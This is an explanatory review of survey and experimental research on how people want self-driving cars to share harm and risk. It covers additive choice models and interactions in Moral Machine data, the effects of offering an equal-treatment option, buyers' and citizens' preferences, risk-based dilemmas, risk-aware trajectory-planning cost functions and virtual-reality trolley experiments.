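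Measuring trade-offs requires a model of how people choose. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes the traditional market research approach, which splits an option's overall appeal into "part-worth utilities", one for each level of each attribute. These add up to a total that works like the option's score in a Bradley–Terry model. If saving one extra person adds 2 points and being young adds 1, the model implies that being young counts half as much as saving one extra person.

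How much these weights change the probability of a choice depends on how far apart the two options' scores already are. An extra point raises an option's chance from 50% to 73% when the scores start equal, but only from 95% to 98% when the option is already 3 points ahead. An AMCE averages over both situations, so an attribute with a constant weight in the model can have a small average effect if other attributes usually put one option far ahead.

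The weights in such a model are meaningful only if people decide by adding things up. The AMCE is a correct average however people make up their minds, but it doesn't describe the cases that depart from that average.

### When features interact

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) tested how well simple addition describes the Moral Machine data. They used about 15.2 million answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. One of their models gives every character a value and adds up the values on each side. Another uses only whether the car must swerve to save a group and whether that group is crossing illegally. A hybrid model combines the two. They also trained a neural network, which could combine the same information in any way that improved its predictions.

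Each model learned from 80% of the data and then predicted the rest:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of both | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with further principles and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

No model could come near 100% accuracy, because players disagree about the same dilemma. Predicting the more popular answer to every dilemma is right only 80.4% of the time, even though the popular answers are calculated from the same data being predicted.

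The hybrid model's score is close to the network's, so adding things up works well for most dilemmas. But its mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of case. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), lists dilemmas in which an additive model predicted the opposite of what most players chose. In the following examples, the car is heading for the person named first, who is crossing illegally, while the other character is crossing legally:

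| Dilemma | Players who saved the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman or cat | 78% | 41% |
| Old woman or cat | 67% | 31% |
| Boy or old man | 65% | 35% |

The model subtracts points from the pregnant woman because she is breaking the law, and more points because the car must swerve to save her. Together these penalties exceed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Most players evidently did not reason like this. When they had to choose between a human and an animal, they saved the human, and whether the human was crossing legally or the car had to swerve mattered much less than in other dilemmas.

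Agrawal and colleagues found such patterns by comparing the hybrid model with the neural network instead of with the raw answers. They had to narrow the search because a basic description of the dilemmas allows more than 11,000 three-way interactions. They did not rely on the raw answers because some are plainly unreliable. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 answers were to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of players chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues call the 99.4% result noise, but chance alone could hardly produce it in 649 answers. A recording error or one visitor answering repeatedly seems more likely.

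The researchers found the dilemmas on which the hybrid model and the network disagreed most, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, added a matching principle to the hybrid model, and repeated the process. After four rounds, the hybrid model predicted as well as the network, and its weights were still readable. The researchers then registered their predictions and tested three of the patterns in new experiments on Mechanical Turk.

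The first pattern was an exception to the preference for saving humans over animals. Participants chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often than the other men, by 11% to 28%, regardless of the car's direction or the signal. The Moral Machine's effect for humans over pets includes dilemmas with criminals, so it averages quite different attitudes to criminals and to other people. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the result as dehumanisation. They acknowledge that a wish to punish criminals, or a judgement about consequences, may also play a part, though they think their model's low value for criminals already covers this.

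Another experiment compared a choice between a child and an old person with the same choice after an adult had joined each side. In an additive model, the two adults cancel out, so adding them should not change the preference. This held in the Moral Machine data except when the young side was crossing illegally. In that case, the adult's presence made players less willing to save the child's group. The new experiment mostly confirmed this pattern. It found a significant difference in three of the four comparisons where the researchers expected one, and in one of the eight where they did not. The researchers suggest that people excuse children who break the law because children may not know better, but expect an adult to know the rules.

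The last experiment concerned crossings without a signal. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, whom participants tended to favour over a man or a large person, that person's chances of being spared were about halfway between those of someone crossing legally and someone crossing illegally. When the car was heading for the man or the large person, participants treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally. All eight comparisons came out as predicted. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that this is motivated reasoning, in which people first decide whom they would rather save and then interpret the unclear legal situation to fit that choice.

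Adding these interactions raised the share of correct predictions by only about one percentage point over the original hybrid model. Omitting them makes little difference to a general description of public opinion, but it could be serious in a machine. A car programmed with the additive weights would kill the pregnant woman to save the cat every time this case arose, against the wishes of nearly four in five players.

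Interactions matter more in some choice experiments than in others. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant interactions between the features of its regulatory proposals, so its averages probably leave out less. But smaller surveys can easily miss interactions. In the 2019 conference paper, the neural network outperformed the simple models only when trained on more than about 100,000 answers, far more than most choice experiments collect.

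## Forced choices, equal treatment and the wording of the question

No statistical method can recover an answer that respondents had no way to give. For example, Moral Machine players could not say that cars should ignore a pedestrian's gender. Bigman and Gray ran three studies to find out what people would choose if they had that option.

### Adding a third answer

For the first study, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in Britain, in samples meant to resemble each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. They replaced the composite accidents with eight direct questions, one for each Moral Machine attribute except species. One question was whether cars should kill children to save elderly people or kill elderly people to save children. About half the respondents, selected at random, had to pick one of the two. The others could also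 answer that the car should treat both groups' lives equally.

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022), the forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. When respondents had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was also an option. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer, where about 40% chose it.

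Respondents were randomly assigned to see the third option or not, so the two groups should have held similar views. If everyone who wanted equal treatment had picked at random when forced to choose, at most 51% of respondents would have saved the women. In fact 87.7% did, which means that most people leaned towards saving women but did not want a car to act on that leaning. The leaning could have been very slight, because a forced choice counts weak and strong preferences equally.

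The final samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons exclude 647 people who failed at least one attention check. One check asked respondents whether they had been able to choose equal treatment, so it may have removed people who overlooked that option and picked a group. These exclusions cannot explain the result for gender, because 64% would still have chosen equal treatment even if all 647 had seen the option and picked a group instead.

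Bigman and Gray also imagine that the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Bigman and Gray think the same reasoning applies to gender, age and status. They point out that a car can easily treat people equally by ignoring such features or not detecting them.

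The equal-treatment option had not mentioned killing, so in the second study Bigman and Gray gave 843 Americans a new third option, that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose equal treatment for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was obedience to the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

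In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One took into account only structural features, such as the number of people at risk. The other also took into account personal features (age, gender and status). Most respondents (89.9%) preferred the first car. This is strong evidence that people oppose a car that uses all the personal features together, but weaker evidence about any one of them, because someone who would let a car favour children but not the rich would also have had to reject the second car.

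### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who created the Moral Machine, replied in *Nature* alongside the criticism. They agree that how researchers measure preferences can affect the results, but they argue that Bigman and Gray's method has its own problems. In the first study, two of the answers described killing someone, while the third sounded purely positive. They suggest that an equally accurate third option would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also note that when Bigman and Gray reworded the option for the second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

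The wording probably caused part of this fall, but the studies' samples also differed. The first study recruited Americans and Britons to match their countries' populations, while the second used American workers from Mechanical Turk. The fall also varied by feature. Support for equal treatment of men and women dropped by only about 5 points, while support for equal treatment regardless of age dropped by 16, from 77.3% to 61.1%.

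Awad and colleagues also argue that players who thought age should not count could have ignored it. The two outcomes in every dilemma differed in at least one other way, so these players could have chosen by whether the car had to swerve, for example. If millions had done this, age would have come last among the nine effects instead of third.

This is true, but ignoring a feature is not the same as being able to reject it. Players would have had to think of the strategy themselves and find some other basis for every decision. The data also could not distinguish someone who believed age must never count from someone who had no opinion, because both would add nothing to the average effect. Many people evidently do not ignore features they would like a car to ignore. If 77% of players had wanted equal treatment of young and old and had answered accordingly, the effect of age could not have exceeded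 0.23, but it was 0.49. Either the players had very different views from Bigman and Gray's respondents, or many of them used age only because they had to choose someone.

The reply's best evidence comes from a part of the website that its creators had not reported before. After the 13 dilemmas, players could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players who wanted the car to treat both alike could set it to the midpoint. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, giving the researchers data from 585,531 people.

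For four attributes (species, number of lives, age and obeying the signal), the slider settings leaned clearly to one side, as players' choices had in the dilemmas. For four others (gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course), the most common setting was the midpoint, which fits the weak effects in the main experiment. The two methods differed clearly only on social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas may have exposed a bias that players would not want a car to act on. Bigman and Gray had made a similar argument about personal features in general.

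The sliders are weaker evidence than the number of users suggests, because the website started each one at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the dilemmas they had just completed. Anyone who left a slider alone was therefore repeating their forced choices. Awad and colleagues got similar results when they counted only sliders that players had moved, but the number of people who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496. For at least one attribute, about two-thirds of users left the slider where the website had set it. Those who did move a slider may have stopped too close to where it started, and the midpoint was not labelled as equal treatment.

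Still, the sliders' starting positions did not stop players from choosing equality for social status. If most players had wanted equality for age, they could have moved that slider to the midpoint too, though they would usually have had to move it further.

### What equal treatment would have the car do

An instruction to treat a man and a woman equally does not determine which of them a car should hit. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people want impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons for a decision. The car still needs a rule for deciding, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next.

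These rules can conflict with other ideas of equality. If a car stays on course and kills a woman who happens to be in its path, her gender plays no part in the outcome, but she does not have the same chance of survival as the man beside the road. A random choice would give them equal chances, but it would also give a group of three the same chance of dying as a single person, which many people would reject.

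Paulo and colleagues presented three dilemmas to 102 people: a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, and a child or an elderly person. Each dilemma appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. In the published example, all three answers mention killing, so the third no longer sounds gentler than the others. When each rule was available, participants chose staying on course 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternation 61%.

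The results varied much more between the dilemmas:

| Feature | Equal treatment, Bigman and Gray's second study | Impartial rule, Paulo and colleagues | Most common slider setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal |
| Status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favouring the young |

In all three methods, most people did not want cars to consider gender or status. The results for age differed: the share of people who wanted cars to ignore it fell from 77% to 61% to 41% as the third option became more explicit about what the car would do. The last figure comes from only 102 participants and could easily be 10 points off, but that would not explain a fall of this size. Many people seem torn between treating everyone equally and saving the child, and the wording can sway them either way. Some may also choose equal treatment because they are undecided.

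*Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* also found mixed views of random choice. Its 330 survey respondents considered random decisions the most just, but slightly more of them preferred decisions based on ethical rules.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave people ways out of 307 dilemmas, based on film plots and on situations that AI systems might face. They added two options to each dilemma, a compromise and one that recast the problem, for example by bringing in someone whose interests the original options had left out. Five people judged each dilemma, and they chose an added option about 60% of the time. Random clicking would have produced 50%, since two of the four options were new. Only the compromise clearly beat chance, with a little over a third of the choices. In one set of dilemmas, people rarely chose either addition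 when the dilemma was about safety or security. So the results are a reason to offer more options in general, but they may not apply to car crashes.

Some specialists object to choosing between only two options. For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 people who design, deploy or regulate self-driving cars or work on related technology. The interviewers described accidents in which the car could only choose whom to kill. Six participants avoided the question even when pressed. One said the car would brake in time, another that it would have more than two options, and a third suggested tossing a coin. An interviewer can record such replies, but on the Moral Machine these people would have had to pick a victim or leave.

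Background information can also influence answers. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, found evidence that the presence of the law affects people's moral judgements of a car that sacrifices its passenger to save more people. Surveys may therefore get different answers about the same crash depending on whether they mention the law.

### Answering as a citizen and as a buyer

Answers also depend on whether respondents are judging a car or thinking of buying one. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six surveys run on Mechanical Turk in 2015, with 1,928 American participants in all. In the first, 76% said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives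 saved.

The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, in some cases with a family member. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) includes a version of the scenario in which 20 pedestrians appear ahead of the car on a bridge, and it can either hit them or plunge into the river with the respondent and a relative inside. On average, the survey respondents still rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral. But when they rated their likelihood of buying each kind of car from 0 to 100, the median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths.

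In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among programs for the car. A program that would kill the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people think everyone would be better off if cars minimised deaths, but each person is tempted to buy one that protects its passengers.

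A government could remove the temptation by requiring all cars to minimise deaths, but respondents tended to oppose this. In the last survey, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths, if it kept people from switching to cars that crash less often. They add that opinions may change, since the surveys measured attitudes at the start of public debate. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (2025) considers a compromise in which the car chooses at random, so that buyers would not be certain to die in such a crash.

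The purchase ratings are respondents' predictions of their own behaviour, so hypothetical bias could affect them. In a commentary on the study, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) object that some scenarios asked respondents to imagine themselves only as passengers. People who buy cars are pedestrians too, and might answer differently if reminded that other people's cars could be programmed to run them over. Martin and colleagues propose describing both positions and asking respondents about other people's purchases as well as their own. The fourth survey had already asked about other people's cars and still found a gap, but it did not ask respondents to imagine themselves as pedestrians.

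The role people imagine themselves in affects their choices. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports four experiments in which 1,390 people in Germany imagined being the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants in the pedestrian role were always the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the passenger role were the least willing. Yet in an experiment with members of an online panel, most participants in the passenger role would have given up their own life to save two or more pedestrians. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, with over 12,000 decisions from the United States and Denmark, also found that people tend to protect whoever's position they are imagining.

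Mayer and colleagues checked whether people had exaggerated their selflessness. They used a technique that pairs a sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December". Respondents say only whether they agree with exactly one of the two. Since researchers know how common such birthdays are, they can work out how many people agree with the sensitive statement without knowing what any individual thinks. People did not give more selfish answers with this added privacy. But the test concerned self-sacrifice, so it does not show whether some of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment because it sounded respectable.

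Studies in other countries have only partly reproduced the conflict between citizens and buyers. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China which programs they would design into a car and which they would buy:

| Program | Would design | Would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 55.7% | 44.1% |
| Protect the passenger | 39.1% | 41.5% |
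| Protect the passenger, but save the greater number when only pedestrians are at risk | 83.9% | 77.4% |

Saving the greater number lost support when people thought about buying, as in the American surveys, but protecting the passenger was no more popular. The third program was far more popular than either, yet when a passenger's life is at stake, it does the same as the second and kills the pedestrians. Participants may have valued its concern for pedestrians in other accidents, or they may have preferred a description that sounded less selfish. It was also always listed last, which could have helped it.

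Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. Most British respondents wanted to buy a self-driving car that would save the most lives or protect their family, while Japanese respondents preferred one that would save pedestrians. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a self-driving car if every car had to follow the same program than if they could choose the program themselves.

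## Asking about risk instead of certain death

In most of the car surveys described so far, respondents know exactly who will die. A real car chooses its speed, following distance and lane position, each of which slightly changes the chance that somebody gets hurt, but it almost never has to choose a victim. Many engineers and philosophers therefore doubt that answers about certain death are much use in deciding how a car should drive. Some researchers have responded by asking about risks instead.

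### The realism objection

Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), collects the objections to certain-death dilemmas. Engineers point out that sensors are noisy, so a car cannot know who would die in each manoeuvre. The philosopher Himmelreich argues that a dilemma requires both a crash that the car cannot avoid and enough control to choose whom it hits, and that the two rarely occur together. Davnall goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) and argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of how tyres grip the road and how little the car can know. Lawlor defends a similar rule on philosophical grounds in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2022).

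Even if a car should always brake in an emergency, it still has to decide how to drive the rest of the time. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, expects automated cars to assess risk continually and decide how much is allowable for themselves and other road users. A car may sometimes have to expose its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or larger one. Krügel takes further examples from Goodall's later work. A car that moves away from one road user within its lane may move closer to another. Braking hard makes it less likely to hit the car in front but more likely to be hit from behind. Human drivers make such choices by instinct on every journey, but a programmer has to make them deliberately.

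These small choices can still shift deaths from one group to another. Krügel gives the example, credited to *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019), of a cycle lane separated from traffic only by a painted line. A car that keeps close to the line endangers cyclists, while one that keeps away from it is more likely to collide with oncoming vehicles. The difference in position will almost certainly harm nobody on any one journey, but it will change who dies over millions of journeys.

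Awad and colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem in their 2020 article, and illustrate it with imaginary numbers:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Both programs save 80 lives. Program A reduces deaths by about four-fifths among passengers and three-quarters among cyclists, while Program B saves nearly all the passengers but hardly any cyclists. A program that killed 25 cyclists and no passengers would also be much safer overall than conventional cars, but it would make cycling more dangerous. Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn about such transfers of risk, which a simple comparison with human drivers can conceal.

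Awad and colleagues accept that answers to certain-death dilemmas do not solve the statistical problem, but regard these answers as a starting point for studying it.

### Two ways to share a risk

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in either of two positions, with these (invented and unrealistically high) chances of death:

| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
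| Position B | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

If cars passed cyclists 1,000 times, about ten cyclists and one passenger would die with position A, and about six of each with position B. A car that minimises total risk takes A, where one fewer person dies. A car that protects the person at greatest risk takes B, where nobody's risk exceeds 0.6%.

A certain-death dilemma cannot distinguish these principles this way, because someone has a 100% chance of dying whichever option the car takes, so protecting the person at greatest risk gives no guidance. Asking about risk is more realistic and also raises an issue of fairness that the older surveys could not test.

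Moral philosophy does not settle the issue either. Krügel, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, notes that a duty never to increase anyone's risk would make ordinary social life nearly impossible. Adding up expected harm avoids this problem but gives large disasters no extra weight, though many people would want it to. Engineers can estimate the risks of positions A and B, but engineering expertise does not determine which risk is acceptable. Krügel concludes that researchers should ask the people who will bear the risks.

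### Staying in the lane

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people in all. In the first, 872 Mechanical Turk workers read about a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of a car. The car can brake in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. The chance of hitting the bystander was 50% for some respondents, while others learned that the car could not estimate it.

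When the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's 50%, nobody wanted the car to swerve. When both risks were 50%, respondents still found staying in the lane more acceptable. According to a summary by the transport organisation Mobility Lab, when the pedestrian's risk was higher, 66% wanted the self-driving car to swerve, compared with 75% who wanted a human driver to. When the bystander's risk was unknown, about 70% preferred staying in the lane, and the pedestrian's risk affected the answers less.

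In its press release *To crash or swerve?* (2018), the Society for Risk Analysis also states that more than 85% of respondents chose to stay in the lane when the risks were known. That figure cannot apply to the cases in which most people wanted to swerve, and it may refer only to cases with equal risks.

Meder and colleagues interpret staying in the lane as a default that people find reasonable even when it does not minimise expected harm. In the Moral Machine, by contrast, players kept the car on course only about 53% of the time. One possible reason is that the Moral Machine's swerves were certain to work as described, whereas Meder's respondents may have suspected that a swerving car is harder to control than the stated risks implied. They may also have thought it wrong to endanger someone on the pavement who had nothing to do with the emergency. The response percentages alone cannot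 distinguish a moral objection to swerving from doubt that it would work.

The second experiment asked 766 people to judge the car after the event. If it had stayed in its lane, whether it hit anyone made no difference to their view of what it should do. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when it hit no one, but fewer than 20% did when the swerve ended in a collision. Yet whether the decision was right depends on what the car could know beforehand, and the outcome beyond that was luck. A manufacturer whose cars swerve should therefore expect harsher judgement after a crash, even if swerving had been the safer choice.

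### Likelihood against severity

Meder's respondents compared the risk to one person with the risk to another. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, also varied how many people an accident would harm. Road planners already make such trade-offs. Krügel points out that many countries have replaced junctions with roundabouts, which have more accidents but fewer serious ones because traffic moves through them slowly.

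Krügel's thesis describes three studies with 1,011 American participants, each of whom judged one dilemma. In the ordinary trolley problem, 92% thought the trolley should be diverted from five people towards one. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% still thought so. As the chance of escape rose to 20%, 50% and 80%, support gradually fell to 49%. At 80%, the trolley would kill one person on average in either direction (5 × 0.2 = 1), assuming it kills everyone it hits. People who care about the expected number of deaths might therefore split evenly.

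In the third study, an empty self-driving car approached a place where the road narrowed, with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of an accident was always 1.0% for the single worker and was 1.0%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2% for the group. When the risks were equal, 90% of participants thought the single worker should bear the risk. This share fell as the group's risk fell, in almost the same way as in the trolley study.

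A car that only tried to avoid collisions would drive towards the group whenever an accident on that side was even slightly less likely. In every such case, about half the participants or more rejected this. Dividing all the risks by roughly a hundred made little difference to the answers. This is good evidence against the claim that people judge small risks by different principles from certain deaths, but it covers only the number of people at risk. Krügel and Uhl did not test whether age or social status would matter as much.

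Risk may also change how people weigh their own safety. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments that asked participants to program their car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury influenced their choices.

### Placing a car between two road users

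The experiment closest to everyday driving involved no emergency. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in an article also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and asked them to choose where it should drive from 99 possible positions. Red bars showed the chance of hitting each road user, which rose as the car got closer to them. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle and rose exponentially towards either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

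The 1,807 participants matched the German population by age, gender and federal state, and each saw one of 29 situations. When the cars on either side had one passenger each, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one car had more passengers, they moved the self-driving car away from it by about 2.2 positions for each extra passenger, which comes to about 9 positions with five passengers on one side and one on the other.

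Participants who wanted only to avoid a collision, or only to protect the person at greatest risk, would have kept the car in the middle. Moving it towards the single passenger makes a collision more likely and puts that passenger at higher risk than anyone in the fuller car. Participants evidently accepted this to protect the larger number. They leaned towards position A in the earlier example, but the move was small, which suggests that many of them also cared about keeping the risks fairly equal or avoiding a crash.

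Some participants imagined being a passenger in the self-driving car, who would be safest in the middle. They too moved it towards the emptier car, by about 1.6 positions for each extra passenger. The difference from the other participants was not statistically significant, but the margin of error is wide, so those imagining themselves as passengers may have been considerably less generous.

Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma over buying self-driving cars may be milder when the danger is only a small risk. People may be more willing to enter a burning building if they have a chance of surviving. However, Krügel and Uhl asked participants only where the car should drive, while the conflict in the 2016 surveys appeared when people thought about buying one. They propose a stricter test, in which participants lose money whenever "their" car has a collision.

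Participants might also have failed to notice that moving the car increased their own risk, so Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back to check. They asked 51 people to put the car where they, as its passengers, would be least likely to have a collision, and the average answer was 49.5, almost exactly the middle. In a final question without pictures, 99 of 108 people answered correctly. The published margin of error implies that individual placements had a standard deviation of about 12 positions, more than the whole shift that five passengers produced in the main study. The averages are therefore informative, but a single participant's placement is weak evidence of that person's principles.

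Participants gave a lone cyclist slightly more room than a lone car passenger, but the difference could be due to chance. Krügel and Uhl mention that extra room could be justified because cyclists impose less danger on others. Greater vulnerability could not justify it here, because a collision would have killed either one.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the research to eight countries and almost 11,000 people. Preferences were very similar across cultures, and in every country the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. This is compatible with the differences between countries in the Moral Machine, because players everywhere also favoured saving more people, and people can agree on how to share risk among anonymous road users while disagreeing on whether the young should come first.

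### From principles to a cost function

A trajectory planner is software that chooses a car's path over the next few seconds. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp built one that considers how each path distributes risk. Geisslinger's thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), is also about this approach. The planner generates many possible paths and predicts where other road users may be. For each path and each person, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do.

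It then applies five principles: reduce the total risk, give priority to the worst-off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and respect a maximum acceptable risk. A cost function combines such considerations into one number for each path, and the car prefers paths with a low cost. A much simplified version with only two of the principles would be

cost = total risk + w × highest individual risk

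The weight w is how much protecting the person at greatest risk matters. In the earlier example, position A scores 1.1 + 1.0w and position B scores 1.2 + 0.6w, where a lower score is better. The scores are equal when w is 0.25. The car chooses A if w is lower than that and B if it is higher.

To help set this weight, researchers could show survey respondents the two positions and gradually make B worse until opinion was evenly divided. If this happened when B gave each person a 0.7% risk, the totals would be 1.1 + 1.0w and 1.4 + 0.7w, which are equal when w is 1. This calculation works only if people's judgements follow the formula, so researchers would need to test the formula on cases they had not used to set the weight. Surveys could also help decide the maximum acceptable risk, or how much less protection someone should get for having caused the danger.

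Carmakers have considered similar calculations. Krügel and Uhl describe patents by Google and Waymo in which a car multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability, adds up the results for each manoeuvre and compares the totals. The patents include risks to pedestrians and other road users but don't specify who decides how bad each harm is. Krügel and Uhl would rather have a public debate about this than leave it to manufacturers. They suggest training driving software on the judgements of a representative sample, which they think could be seen as a form of collective consent. That is a generous interpretation, because the people exposed to more risk by the majority's judgements may not have agreed to it. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, other researchers favour combining laypeople's intuitions with expert judgement.

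The choice of weights affects both the total risk and who bears it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares planners with an egoistic, an altruistic and a collective view of risk. The egoistic planner gives no weight to the risk to others. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk because it put so much on the car itself. With the collective planner, a small increase in the car's own risk greatly reduced the risk to everyone else. Most participants in Germany seemed willing to accept this kind of trade-off. OODA Loop's *Autonomous cars with 'social sensitivity' cut threat to road users, study finds* reports a similar result, with the largest gains for cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists.

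### The difficulty of small probabilities

Questions about risk resemble real driving more closely than questions about certain death, but they are harder to answer. Most people have little sense of the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in a million. Krügel and Uhl's German participants had to pass two control questions to take part. The results therefore exclude people who misunderstood the task, whom a government could not exclude from a public decision. Participants also learned only that the risks were "very small, but not zero".

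In the American studies, participants gave similar answers whether the risks were close to 100% or to 1%. They may have reasoned correctly that only the ratio between the two risks mattered, or they may have ignored how small both risks were. Either would lead to the same choice between two lane positions, so the answers don't show which explanation is right.

The size of the risk matters when safety has to be traded against something else. A car can usually reduce the danger to everyone by driving more slowly, so its designers must decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Neither Meder's nor Krügel and Uhl's participants could choose a slower journey. Someone who reacts in the same way to a risk of one in a hundred and one in a million would accept the same delay to remove either, although removing the first would save 10,000 times as many lives.

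Researchers could make the numbers easier to grasp by giving the number of deaths for a whole country, as Awad and colleagues do with their two programs. Respondents would then compare 15 passengers and 5 cyclists killed with 1 passenger and 19 cyclists killed, instead of tiny fractions of a percent. The deaths would again be certain, but respondents wouldn't know who the victims would be.

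## Virtual-reality driving experiments

People who read about an accident in a survey can usually take as long as they like to answer and don't see or hear the victims, whereas a driver sees the people ahead and has a few seconds to act. Some researchers get closer to the driver's situation with virtual reality (VR), usually a headset that surrounds the participant with a computer-generated scene. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) ranks ways of simulating future technology by how faithful they are, with text lowest, followed by pictures such as the Moral Machine's, VR, and physical simulations, such as having a real robot give people orders.

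In VR, participants can steer instead of stating an opinion, they have to act before the collision, and the researcher decides whether they see it from inside or outside the car. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, almost all of which justify VR on the grounds that behaviour in a lifelike scene should be closer to real behaviour than written answers are.

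### What people say and what they do

*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016), an experiment without cars, found a large difference between the answers of people who read a dilemma and the actions of people who faced it in virtual reality. It used the version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a footbridge. Half of the 40 participants read the dilemma. The other half wore a headset, stood on a virtual footbridge and had ten seconds to push the man with a joystick. Among the readers, 20% called pushing him acceptable and 10% said they would do it. Among those with headsets, 70% pushed him. In a repeat with 60 members of the public, the corresponding figures were 10%, 10% and 63%.

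Francis and colleagues suggest that seeing the five people makes the consequences of doing nothing weigh more heavily. But the two groups differed in other ways. A recorded voice told the headset group that they could save the five by pushing the man, and that if they were going to push him, they should "do it now". In the repeat, the headset group happened to score higher on a psychopathy questionnaire, although the scores did not predict who pushed. The joystick probably did not cause the difference between the groups, because 40 other people answered written dilemmas much the same way with a joystick as with keys.

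Pucci and Gagliardi describe a later experiment in which about half of the headset participants pushed, compared with 18% of readers. Making the five victims easier to see and hear did not change this result, which counts against the explanation Francis and colleagues prefer. The gap seems real, but its cause is unclear.

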